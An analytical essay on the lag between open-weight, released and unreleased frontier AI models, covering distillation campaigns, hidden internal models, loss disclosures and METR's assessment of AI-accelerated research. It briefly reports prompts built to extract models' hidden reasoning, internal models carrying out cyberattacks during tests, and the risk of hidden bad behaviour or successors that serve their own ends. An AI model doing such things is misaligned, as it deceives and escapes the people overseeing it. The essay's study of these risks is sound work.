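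Having many chips is not enough to keep a developer close to the best released models. Amazon has one of the largest cloud businesses in the world, but its model Ergo trails them by about three months more than K3.1 Pro does.

### What distillation can transfer

In its original sense, distillation trains a small "student" model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next word. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities in a closed model, so they train on its written answers. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, describes a typical early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from Alibaba.

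In distillation, developers train a model on another model's answers, which they need to collect only once and can then reuse. DeepSeek trained a model with 7 billion parameters on the output of R1, which has about 37 billion active at a time. The smaller model solved 93% of the problems on the mathematics benchmark MATH, compared with 97% for R1. On GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, it scored only 49%, compared with 72% for R1. Distillation seems to pass on a narrow skill more easily than broad knowledge.

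Epoch AI concludes that distillation might reduce the computing power needed for a given level of general ability severalfold, though it calls the evidence patchy. Even with a fivefold saving, a company with a tenth of the leader's chips would have only half the computing power it needed to keep up. Epoch AI still considers distillation the most convincing of its three explanations for how followers keep up.

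People who train models tend to consider distillation less important. Lambert explains in *How distillation is used today* that developers mainly use it early in fine-tuning, when they show the model about a million worked answers to teach it to reason. Distilled answers are most useful when a laboratory enters a field it has never trained for, such as research-level physics. After distillation, the model still needs extensive reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error. As laboratories do more of this, the early stage contributes less to the final result. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that projects that publish their full methods have struggled to use the strongest ones.

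*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by someone at the AI company Zyphra, also argues that distilled data mostly gets training started and that the real gains in ability come from reinforcement learning. Zyphra itself chooses distillation over hiring human experts, and the author suspects that Chinese laboratories do the same because it is cheaper and less trouble, though they could find experts at home if they had to.

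### The American accusation and the Chinese defense

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory about "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" by Chinese companies, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies described fraudulent accounts, resellers that hide where a request comes from, and prompts designed to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. They also objected that the $5.6 million training cost given for DeepSeek's model leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

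The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the government was probably aware of the campaigns. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

At a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had already told American officials that distillation was a standard technique, and that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, though they made no firm commitments. Distillation is indeed legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to build competitors. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the American agencies acknowledged that developers also use it for legitimate work.

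Chinese companies have almost certainly distilled American models on a large scale. In February Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had conducted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, Lawfare reports. That is many times the million or so examples that Lambert describes for the early stage of fine-tuning. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and government documents, which show that distillation is widespread in industry and that Beijing encourages it, but not how good the models would have been without it.

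CyberScoop reports that the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Fable 5, for its K2 and K3 models. But Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3, because Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 came out. Both could be right if Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers but had little time to use them.

Distillation probably shortens the lag without being the main reason it is short. Washington has an interest in concluding that it is the main reason, since that would justify restrictions, and people close to the Chinese companies have an interest in concluding that it isn't. Lambert, who does this kind of training himself and favors open models, is not neutral either. But his account, unlike the official one, explains why companies still need large amounts of reinforcement learning after they have collected another model's answers.

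### If the leaders stopped releasing

Leading laboratories could respond by keeping their strongest models to themselves or selling them only to selected customers. Epoch AI thinks this would make it hard for companies with few chips to keep up through distillation. The agencies suggested a milder measure, secretly degrading the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that wrongly suspected customers would then get worse answers without knowing it.

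Followers could still use the best open models as teachers, which Lambert thinks may be easier to learn from because developers can modify them. They could also pay human experts, buy practice environments and hire former employees of the leading laboratories. All of this would cost more, and some of it would take longer.

If the best models were kept secret, other laboratories would probably miss seeing what those models can do more than they would miss the models' answers. They followed o1 because they could see that training a model to reason worked, and roughly what such a model could do. If OpenAI had kept it secret, they might have used their limited chips for something else. A company that announces what its secret model has achieved still gives other laboratories part of this help, even if they can't use the model.

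Withholding a model also costs the leaders sales that help pay for the next one, so they are more likely to delay releases than to stop them. If they released each model six months after finishing it, and followers learned mainly from releases, the gap between released models would stay at a few months, but followers would be about six months further behind the laboratories' best work.

### Whether open releases will continue

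Companies publish weights when it suits them, and several have changed their minds. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in favor of open models. By April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed at first, according to Epoch AI. In October an article about Meta in Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, announced that American open weights were back. The Chinese company Baidu became more open, publishing the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success. Alibaba has shown signs of becoming less open, but in July it promised to publish the weights of a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

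Competition among the companies behind the leaders helps explain why they keep publishing weights. Four Kimi models and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 have each been the leading open model, and a company that stops publishing gives up its place to a rival. But a company that caught up with the leaders might decide it could earn more by keeping its weights private.

Governments could also end the releases. In July, Lambert warned in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that American policy might permanently marginalize open models. Later that month, Microsoft defended them in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and the US government decided against a ban. In October, Interconnects noted new regulatory controls in the United States and China.

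Beijing's choice affects the lag more, because the leading open models are Chinese. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that when Moonshot announced K3, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, was surprised that China still allowed the release of weights for such a capable model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that government support has played a substantial part in China's open releases, and warns that this support may not last.

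By Raschka's figures, without the Chinese models the public lag on December 3 would have been 177 days instead of 93, and the best public model would have been Ergo. If every company had stopped publishing weights that day, people could have kept using K3.1 Pro indefinitely, but a year later it would have been at least 15 months behind the best closed model.

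## How far unreleased models run ahead of released ones

Raschka and Epoch AI count the lag from when a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has usually been using it for some time by then. A laboratory's full lead over the public is therefore the public lag plus a hidden lead, the time between its staff getting a model and customers getting one as good. The hidden lead is hard to measure because companies seldom give dates for their internal models. The few cases with usable dates suggest that it usually peaks at between one and three and a half months.

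### Two results from mathematics

OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August 2025 but withheld another model that had performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *The Hidden AI Frontier*, Delaney and Acharya (2025) cited this as an example of how far laboratories' private systems can run ahead of public ones. They expected the public to wait months for the mathematics model.

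In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three that had a sign error the next day. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

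Both results are evidence of a hidden lead, but neither shows how long it is. Measuring it would require testing released models on the same problems under the same conditions and finding the date when one first did as well.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic has published enough dates to measure the hidden lead of one model fairly well. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff got an early version on February 24, after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. It was the company's first review of this kind. On April 7 Anthropic announced the model but gave access only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work. It restricted access largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, though it said its safety policy had not required the restriction.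 On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

Staff therefore had a model of this class 42 days before the partners and 105 days, or three and a half months, before the general public. The version staff used in February was probably weaker than the finished one, which would make the true lead shorter. The lead could also be longer, because Fable 5's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so the public still lacked some of the hacking ability in June. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because it was an unusually big jump, and companies have less reason to delay most new models.

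In June the hidden lead shrank to almost nothing. Fable 5 runs on the same weights as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described that month as the most capable model it had trained. Like the public lag, the hidden lead drops at a major release and then grows until the next one.

### Model 2

By mid-July Anthropic again had an internal model more capable than its released ones. The Risk Report it published on August 14, reviewed in Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes two internal models, Model 1 and Model 2. Model 1 is broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. Model 2 is "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", though the improvement is smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

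Anthropic employees use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The Risk Report says Anthropic has no current plans to release it. The company told Axios that Model 2 is one of many exploratory models that it routinely trains and doesn't intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

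Two measurements give different impressions of the size of Model 2's lead. On the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates with about a month of progress. But on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

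There are several reasons why a general index can show a small lead when research tasks show a larger one:

- **Averaging.** An index combines many subjects, so a model that improves mainly at research gains little on it. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives an example from released models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on Epoch AI's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but on software engineering alone Fable leads by 167 to 164.
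- **Polish.** Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic didn't bother to give Model 2 the range of general skills that customers expect, because only its staff would use it.
- **Easy tests.** Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can't register much improvement. In the equation behind Epoch AI's index, an improvement that raises a score from 50% to 63% on a hard test raises a score of 95% to only 97% on an equally sensitive easy one. Anthropic admits that its most concrete task-based tests no longer capture increases in its models' abilities.

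The research test doesn't simply follow general progress, since Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview and did worse on it. Model 2 leads Mythos Preview by 8 points and Mythos 5 by 12.5, but nobody can convert either lead into months without a steady trend to compare it with. Mowshowitz presumes that Model 2 is several releases ahead for internal purposes, but his main evidence is Anthropic's statement that the jump to it was smaller than the jump to Mythos Preview. That sets only an upper limit, and the actual jump could be much smaller.

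On general ability, Model 2 probably didn't stay ahead of released models for long. Fable 5.1 came out around the end of August, about six weeks after the period the Risk Report covers. On Anthropic's December version of the AECI, Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points above Fable 5. The August and December versions are not on the same scale, but 4.7 points is so much more than Model 2's 1.5-point lead over Fable 5 that Fable 5.1 very likely overtook Model 2. Whether it also did so on research tasks is not public.

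### Three internal models with scores

The best evidence on unreleased models is Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the record on December 4. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, who had published OpenAI's record in November and proposed that laboratories use loss to set common limits. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, which helps explain why companies rarely publish them.

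Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology publication, lists their AECI scores. Each is shown here beside the score of the best Claude model on sale at about the same time.

| 2026 | Best released Claude model | Unreleased model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August | Fable 5.1: 174.6 | 175.8 | 1.2 |
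| September | Opus 5.5: 177.4 | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | Fable 5.2: 179.4 | 186.3 | 6.9 |

The August model was no longer ahead once Opus 5.5 came out in September. The September model stayed ahead longer, since it already scored higher than Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released around the beginning of November. Anthropic therefore had a model at that level one to two months before its customers did, depending on the exact date in September. By December 4, when Fable 5.2 was still the best Claude model on sale, the lead had grown to two to three months.

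The November model's lead in months can't be known until somebody releases a model that matches it. A commenter on *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) estimated it at three and a half months by dividing the 6.9-point lead by a pace of 2 points a month. That pace is close to that of Anthropic's released models, which gained about 1.9 points a month between June and November. The three unreleased models improved by about 3.5 points a month, and at that pace the lead is two months.

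Anthropic tested the Claude models with its best internal settings, so customers may see somewhat weaker performance than these scores suggest. It tested OpenAI's models with the public settings, which probably put them at a disadvantage. With those settings, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November, nearly 10 points below Anthropic's best unreleased model.

### What loss can't tell outsiders

OpenAI also has a stronger model than it sells. On its own measure of loss, which isn't comparable with Anthropic's, an unreleased model reached 0.732 in November, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Lower is better. There is no reliable way to translate the difference into ability or months. Kaplan's comparison of older OpenAI models shows why:

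| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. But o3, which had almost the same loss as GPT-4o, scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o because it had received far more reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes loss tends to put a floor under a model's abilities but not a ceiling.

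Open models give a rough idea of how much improvement is not reflected in loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open reasoning models with the same loss (perplexity is another way of expressing loss). Their scores on Epoch AI's index still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models (95% interval 35% to 75%). He was unsure whether this holds for closed models. If it does, comparing models by loss would miss about half of a laboratory's progress.

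### The case that little is hidden

Aaron Staley, another commenter on Lifland's post, sees nothing unusual in the same numbers. He calculated that a successor to Opus 5.5 would have scored about 185 in mid-November if Anthropic had kept up its recent pace, which is close to the unreleased model's 186.3. If he is right, the unreleased model is simply the next product, a few months early.

The wait between training a model and releasing it doesn't seem to have lengthened much either. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Mythos Preview's class reached general release three and a half months after its first internal use. The two periods aren't quite comparable, since the first includes months of fine-tuning, but they don't suggest that companies are keeping models private for longer.

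The sceptics are probably right that there is no secret line of far stronger models, at least at Anthropic. But a model can be useful to the people who have it first without being ahead of the trend. A company that always has its next model two or three months before its customers do has a permanent head start on them, including those that compete with it.

### Why companies release quickly

Companies avoid holding back finished models for long mainly because sales help pay for the next one. The price they can charge for a model also falls with time. A company that held a model back for six months would be selling it against rivals' newer models and open-weight models that had caught up.

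Customers also find uses and faults that staff don't. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that only a full public release reveals what a model can really do.

### Why they hold models back

Anthropic cited misuse as its reason for restricting Mythos Preview. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios. Governments can also impose delays. By late June, the US government had placed export controls on Claude Fable and restricted the release of GPT-5.6, according to the AI Futures Project's essay.

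Another reason to hold back a very large model is the cost of running it on scarce chips. Mowshowitz thinks the relatively low uptake of Fable 5 is a reason not to release something still more powerful.

Secrecy matters more as models become better at AI research. Delaney and Acharya asked why a company would give its competitors tools that could speed up its own work. They pointed to Google, whose engineers had an internal coding assistant trained on the company's private data. Rivals also can't distill a model they can't query, although they can still distill the released models that its owner trains with its help.

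A delay for safety ends when the safeguards are ready, which took Anthropic about two months for Mythos Preview. But the motive for keeping a good research tool private lasts, and it gets stronger with each model. Model 2 may be an early example of a model kept private for this reason, though Anthropic describes it as an ordinary experiment.

### The same delay can hide more

As with open and closed models, the capability gap between unreleased and released models can widen while the delay stays the same. Anthropic's released models gained 1.9 points a month between June and November, and at that rate a three-month delay leaves a gap of 5.7 points. At half that rate, the gap would be about 3 points. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. If a company kept the same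 release delay throughout, its unreleased models would now be almost twice as far ahead as before.

Anthropic's gap grew from 1.2 points to 6.9 in about three months, which is more than faster progress alone can explain. The delay before release also seems to have lengthened. In June the company released a model with the same weights as the best one it had trained, but when it released Fable 5.2 in November, it already had something better. Three internal models are too few to establish a trend, and the next major release could close most of the gap.

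### An asset that can be stolen

Delaney and Acharya call the hidden frontier of unreleased models both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability. It is an advantage because military uses appear first in internal models, as does the ability to do much of the work of AI research. The months before release can also serve as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms use the new model to find and fix flaws before attackers get anything similar.

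The gap between internal and released models is a vulnerability because someone could steal an internal model. That would give a spy the whole lead at once, whereas stealing a released model gains little over waiting for an open equivalent. RAND has defined five levels of security for AI laboratories, the highest of which should stop the world's most capable attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as aligned with the second level. Delaney and Acharya thought that the highest level would be too expensive for any single company, and that market pressure would come too late because good security takes time to build.

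They also worried that an attacker or a fault in training could leave an internal model with hidden bad behavior, which it might pass on to the models it helps build. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, written in January 2025, argues that testing a model just before its release does nothing about theft or misuse inside the company. METR proposed testing for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. SiliconANGLE has since reported that Anthropic models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests, and that an unreleased model was responsible for one of the breaches.

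### The case against delay

*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively advises companies not to delay public release unless they also slow down development and internal use, which is nearly the opposite of the usual recommendation. An AI that automates research inside a company shapes the goals of its successors. By the time a dangerous successor is ready for release, it may be too late to stop it, whether it serves its own ends or those of a few people. Delaying only the release also gives society less time to notice what is happening and limits the best models to fewer people. The essay suggests that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

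The writer takes two objections seriously. The first is misuse. The writer accepts that delay probably helps in the short term, but the longer term is less clear, since wider access also helps defenders and spares society a sudden jump in what attackers can do. The second, which the writer considers plausibly the biggest, is that competitors could use a released model in their own research or distill it, which would speed up AI development everywhere and shorten the leader's lead.

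Whether the second effect is harmful depends on who is judging. A lab that wants its lead to compound has good reason to avoid it. Someone who fears that one company will become too powerful should welcome the shorter lead, but not the faster race that comes with it. The essay suggests that companies could release a model but block its use for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. This would protect the leader's research advantage while letting the public use the model for everything else.

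Dario Amodei has proposed limiting internal use instead. According to Faisal, laboratories would agree not to use a new frontier model for AI research for a set number of days after training it. This would reduce the part of the hidden lead that is most likely to compound, but it would need inspectors. Kaplan wants independent evaluators to work inside the laboratories with access to unreleased models, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to this.

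### Adding the hidden lead to the public lag

Adding the two parts gives an estimate of how long a lab has before anyone can download a model as good as its best one.

| Estimate | Hidden lead | Public lag | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 1 month (Model 2 on Anthropic's index) | 2 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its release) | 3 months |
| Middle | 2 to 3 months (Kaplan's figures on December 4) | 4 months (Epoch AI's average for early 2026) | 6 to 7 months |
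| High | 3.5 months (Mythos Preview to Fable 5) | 6 months (Epoch AI's stricter definition of a match) | 9.5 months |

Tests with private questions put the public lag at 8 to 10 months, which would raise the total to about a year. On the middle estimate, a leading laboratory is roughly twice as far ahead of the public as the usual comparisons of released models suggest. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, so the laboratory's software would be about twice as efficient as the best public equivalent, compared with 1.4 times for a three-month lead.

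Adding the two periods assumes that followers start catching up only when a model is released. They often start earlier, because they work on similar ideas and hear what the leaders have achieved, so the periods overlap and the total may be too high. Adding them also assumes that no other company releases an equally good model first. OpenAI, for example, could end Anthropic's hidden lead at any time by releasing a model as good as Anthropic's November model.

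Other assumptions could make the total too low. The figures describe general ability, and Model 2's results suggest that a laboratory can be further ahead on the research tasks it cares about most. The figures also come mostly from Anthropic, which has disclosed more about its internal models than its competitors have. A company that disclosed nothing could have a longer lead without outsiders knowing. The estimates also assume that developers keep publishing weights.

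## Whether AI-assisted research is already widening the lead

A laboratory that is half a year ahead of the public can use its best model to build the next one while no one else has a comparable model. If a short lead compounds, the effect should appear first in AI-assisted research. There is now good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. But a lead grows only if competitors speed up less, and the evidence about them is much more limited.

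### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Most of what outsiders know comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked from mid-August to the end of October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

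Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR kept control of its conclusions, but readers cannot check the evidence for many of them.

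METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyze the data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticized a company's redactions.

### About twice the old pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

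| Calculation | Recent pace, relative to the earlier pace |
| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

The overall judgment also draws on the redacted evidence. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that most but not all of METR's team agreed with that judgment. He also explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The result varies more when METR changes its assumptions about the spread of task difficulty, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. If Anthropic had a slow stretch before late 2025, its later progress would look faster than it was.

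The acceleration is hard to see from outside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) grants that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting change in pace more plausible.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI mattered considerably in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it calls that figure substantially uncertain. AI does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So METR's finding is mainly about people working faster with AI.

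### Anthropic's account of itself

Anthropic had been more cautious in public. In its August Risk Report, it said that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). It was less sure in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup factor just below two, and that it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

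METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and the extra speed must plausibly come from AI. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

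Five days after METR's assessment came out, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to the amended prospectus, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction, since one statement is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

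The prospectus therefore adds a forecast to METR's measurement. Anthropic knows more than anyone else about its own research, but it was also preparing to sell shares. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), interprets the company's core business plan as using AI to automate AI research, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Anthropic therefore had reason to tell investors that the plan was working.

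AI help also doesn't explain all of Anthropic's progress. The company credited the gains it could identify in Claude Mythos Preview to human researchers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic interviewed those researchers to check that they had not relied much on earlier models. In an essay on AI that builds AI, Anthropic wrote that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was far behind them at choosing goals.

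### Forecasts of automated research

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which they say is five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario.

They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning roughly when a company would rather depend entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers working without AI. Everyone in the group now thinks this will probably happen in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Before the update, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

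The group's extrapolation from what staff say about their own productivity points to mid-2028, while its full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. Three months earlier, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had barely changed the forecasts. Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. METR's result surprised the group, but a model that gave it such a low probability three months ago is also a shaky basis for a new forecast.

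Others had forecast short timelines for automating AI research before METR's assessment. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May that there was a 60% or higher chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of full automation of AI research by the same date at a little under 30%, up from a recent estimate of about 15%.

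All of these dates assume that companies continue at full speed. In November Anthropic delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement, according to an Ars Technica article listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). At twice the old pace, 14 days bring about as much progress as a month did before. That is a small part of a six-month lead, but a laboratory that waited before using every new model would lose that much progress each time.

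### Lines of code and staff surveys

To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI must make researchers much more than twice as productive, because progress also depends on chips. Cotra estimates that if computing power for training grows as before, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and she uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If researchers and chips for experiments matter equally, research labor has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Because easy ideas also run out sooner at a faster pace, her guess is about 10 times.

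Researchers' output is a much weaker measure than it sounds. In a July post on METR's website, Kwa (2026) examined Anthropic's statement that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job. If it took about half their time before AI, and AI helped with nothing else, total output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.8, under the standard economic formula. The result barely changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other.

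The new code may also be worth less per line than the old code. AI tends to write more lines for the same function, and people now write programs they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa's central estimate was 2.5, and some of his colleagues at METR thought he was inferring too much from one number.

In a formula that gives labor a weight of 0.55 and chips 0.45, a 2.8-fold increase in output per researcher speeds up research progress only 1.8 times, and doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold increase. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would take a 10-fold increase, because she also accounts for training compute, which AI doesn't speed up, and for ideas getting harder to find. With estimates this far apart, researcher productivity is not a reliable guide to the pace of progress.

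Surveys are even weaker evidence. In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report, which relied partly on a staff survey about how useful the model was. METR thought the results provided little evidence because of the small sample, the way Anthropic asked the questions and the coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR has particular reason to distrust such answers because in its own 2025 randomized trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

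Claims of this kind have since become more dramatic. Anthropic reported that staff felt four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* read the claim literally, as everyone doing four hours of work in each hour, and judged it very unlikely. By October, staff who voted with emoji in Slack polls put the figure at about 12, which METR treated as very loose evidence. The figure is close to Cotra's estimate of 10, but the polls are too informal for the match to mean much. Staff also can't tell from their own work whether a rival is speeding up as much, which matters more for the size of a lead.

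### How much of the speed-up is chips

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that as coding gets faster, research is limited more by hardware and the need to check results. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. Now they try far more ideas, and each one needs chips.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this to object to the 80% figure. If AI makes researchers several times as productive, a sensible company will give them several times as many chips for experiments, because otherwise the extra ideas go untested. With the weights of 0.55 and 0.45, AI then accounts for only 44% of the acceleration and the additional chips for 36%, leaving 20% unexplained.

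METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a different use of chips. It also saw no significant shortage of chips for experiments over the next twelve months, but Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can buy or reassign more of them. His argument is weakest in assuming that extra chips always cost the same. If Anthropic had to take them from paying customers, they would cost more and it would use fewer. He calculates that their price would have to rise about 2.5 times with each doubling to bring AI's share back to 80%.

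His view is persuasive on one point. A large increase in experiments must have taken chips from somewhere, and METR's public evidence doesn't rule out this shift of chips as a major cause. If he is right, the AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 is too high, because a doubling that is 44% due to AI implies an AI speed-up of only about 1.4.

The need for chips makes a lasting lead more likely in one respect, because competitors can download a research assistant but not the chips to test its ideas. The more of the research speed-up that comes from chips, the less of it competitors can get from public weights. Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus.

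### What 1.9 and 1.4 say about rivals

METR's figure falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Because the 1.4 still includes Anthropic's models, it doesn't measure how much other developers have sped up. METR offers two possible explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is the scores catching up. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals', so comparing them with rivals' high earlier scores would make its recent progress look slower than it is.

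It's also possible that Anthropic sped up while others mostly didn't, which would lower the combined figure too. The public numbers are consistent with a lead that is growing quickly and with one that isn't growing at all.

The lag of open-weight models is a separate check. Suppose a follower is four months behind when the leader suddenly starts to progress at 1.9 times the old pace. The table shows where each would be a year later.

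| What the follower does | Lag after a year | Capability gap, in months of progress at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stays at the old pace | 7.8 months | 14.8 |
| Speeds up to 1.4 times at once | 5.3 months | 10 |
| Speeds up to 1.9 times, four months after the leader | 4 months | 7.6 |
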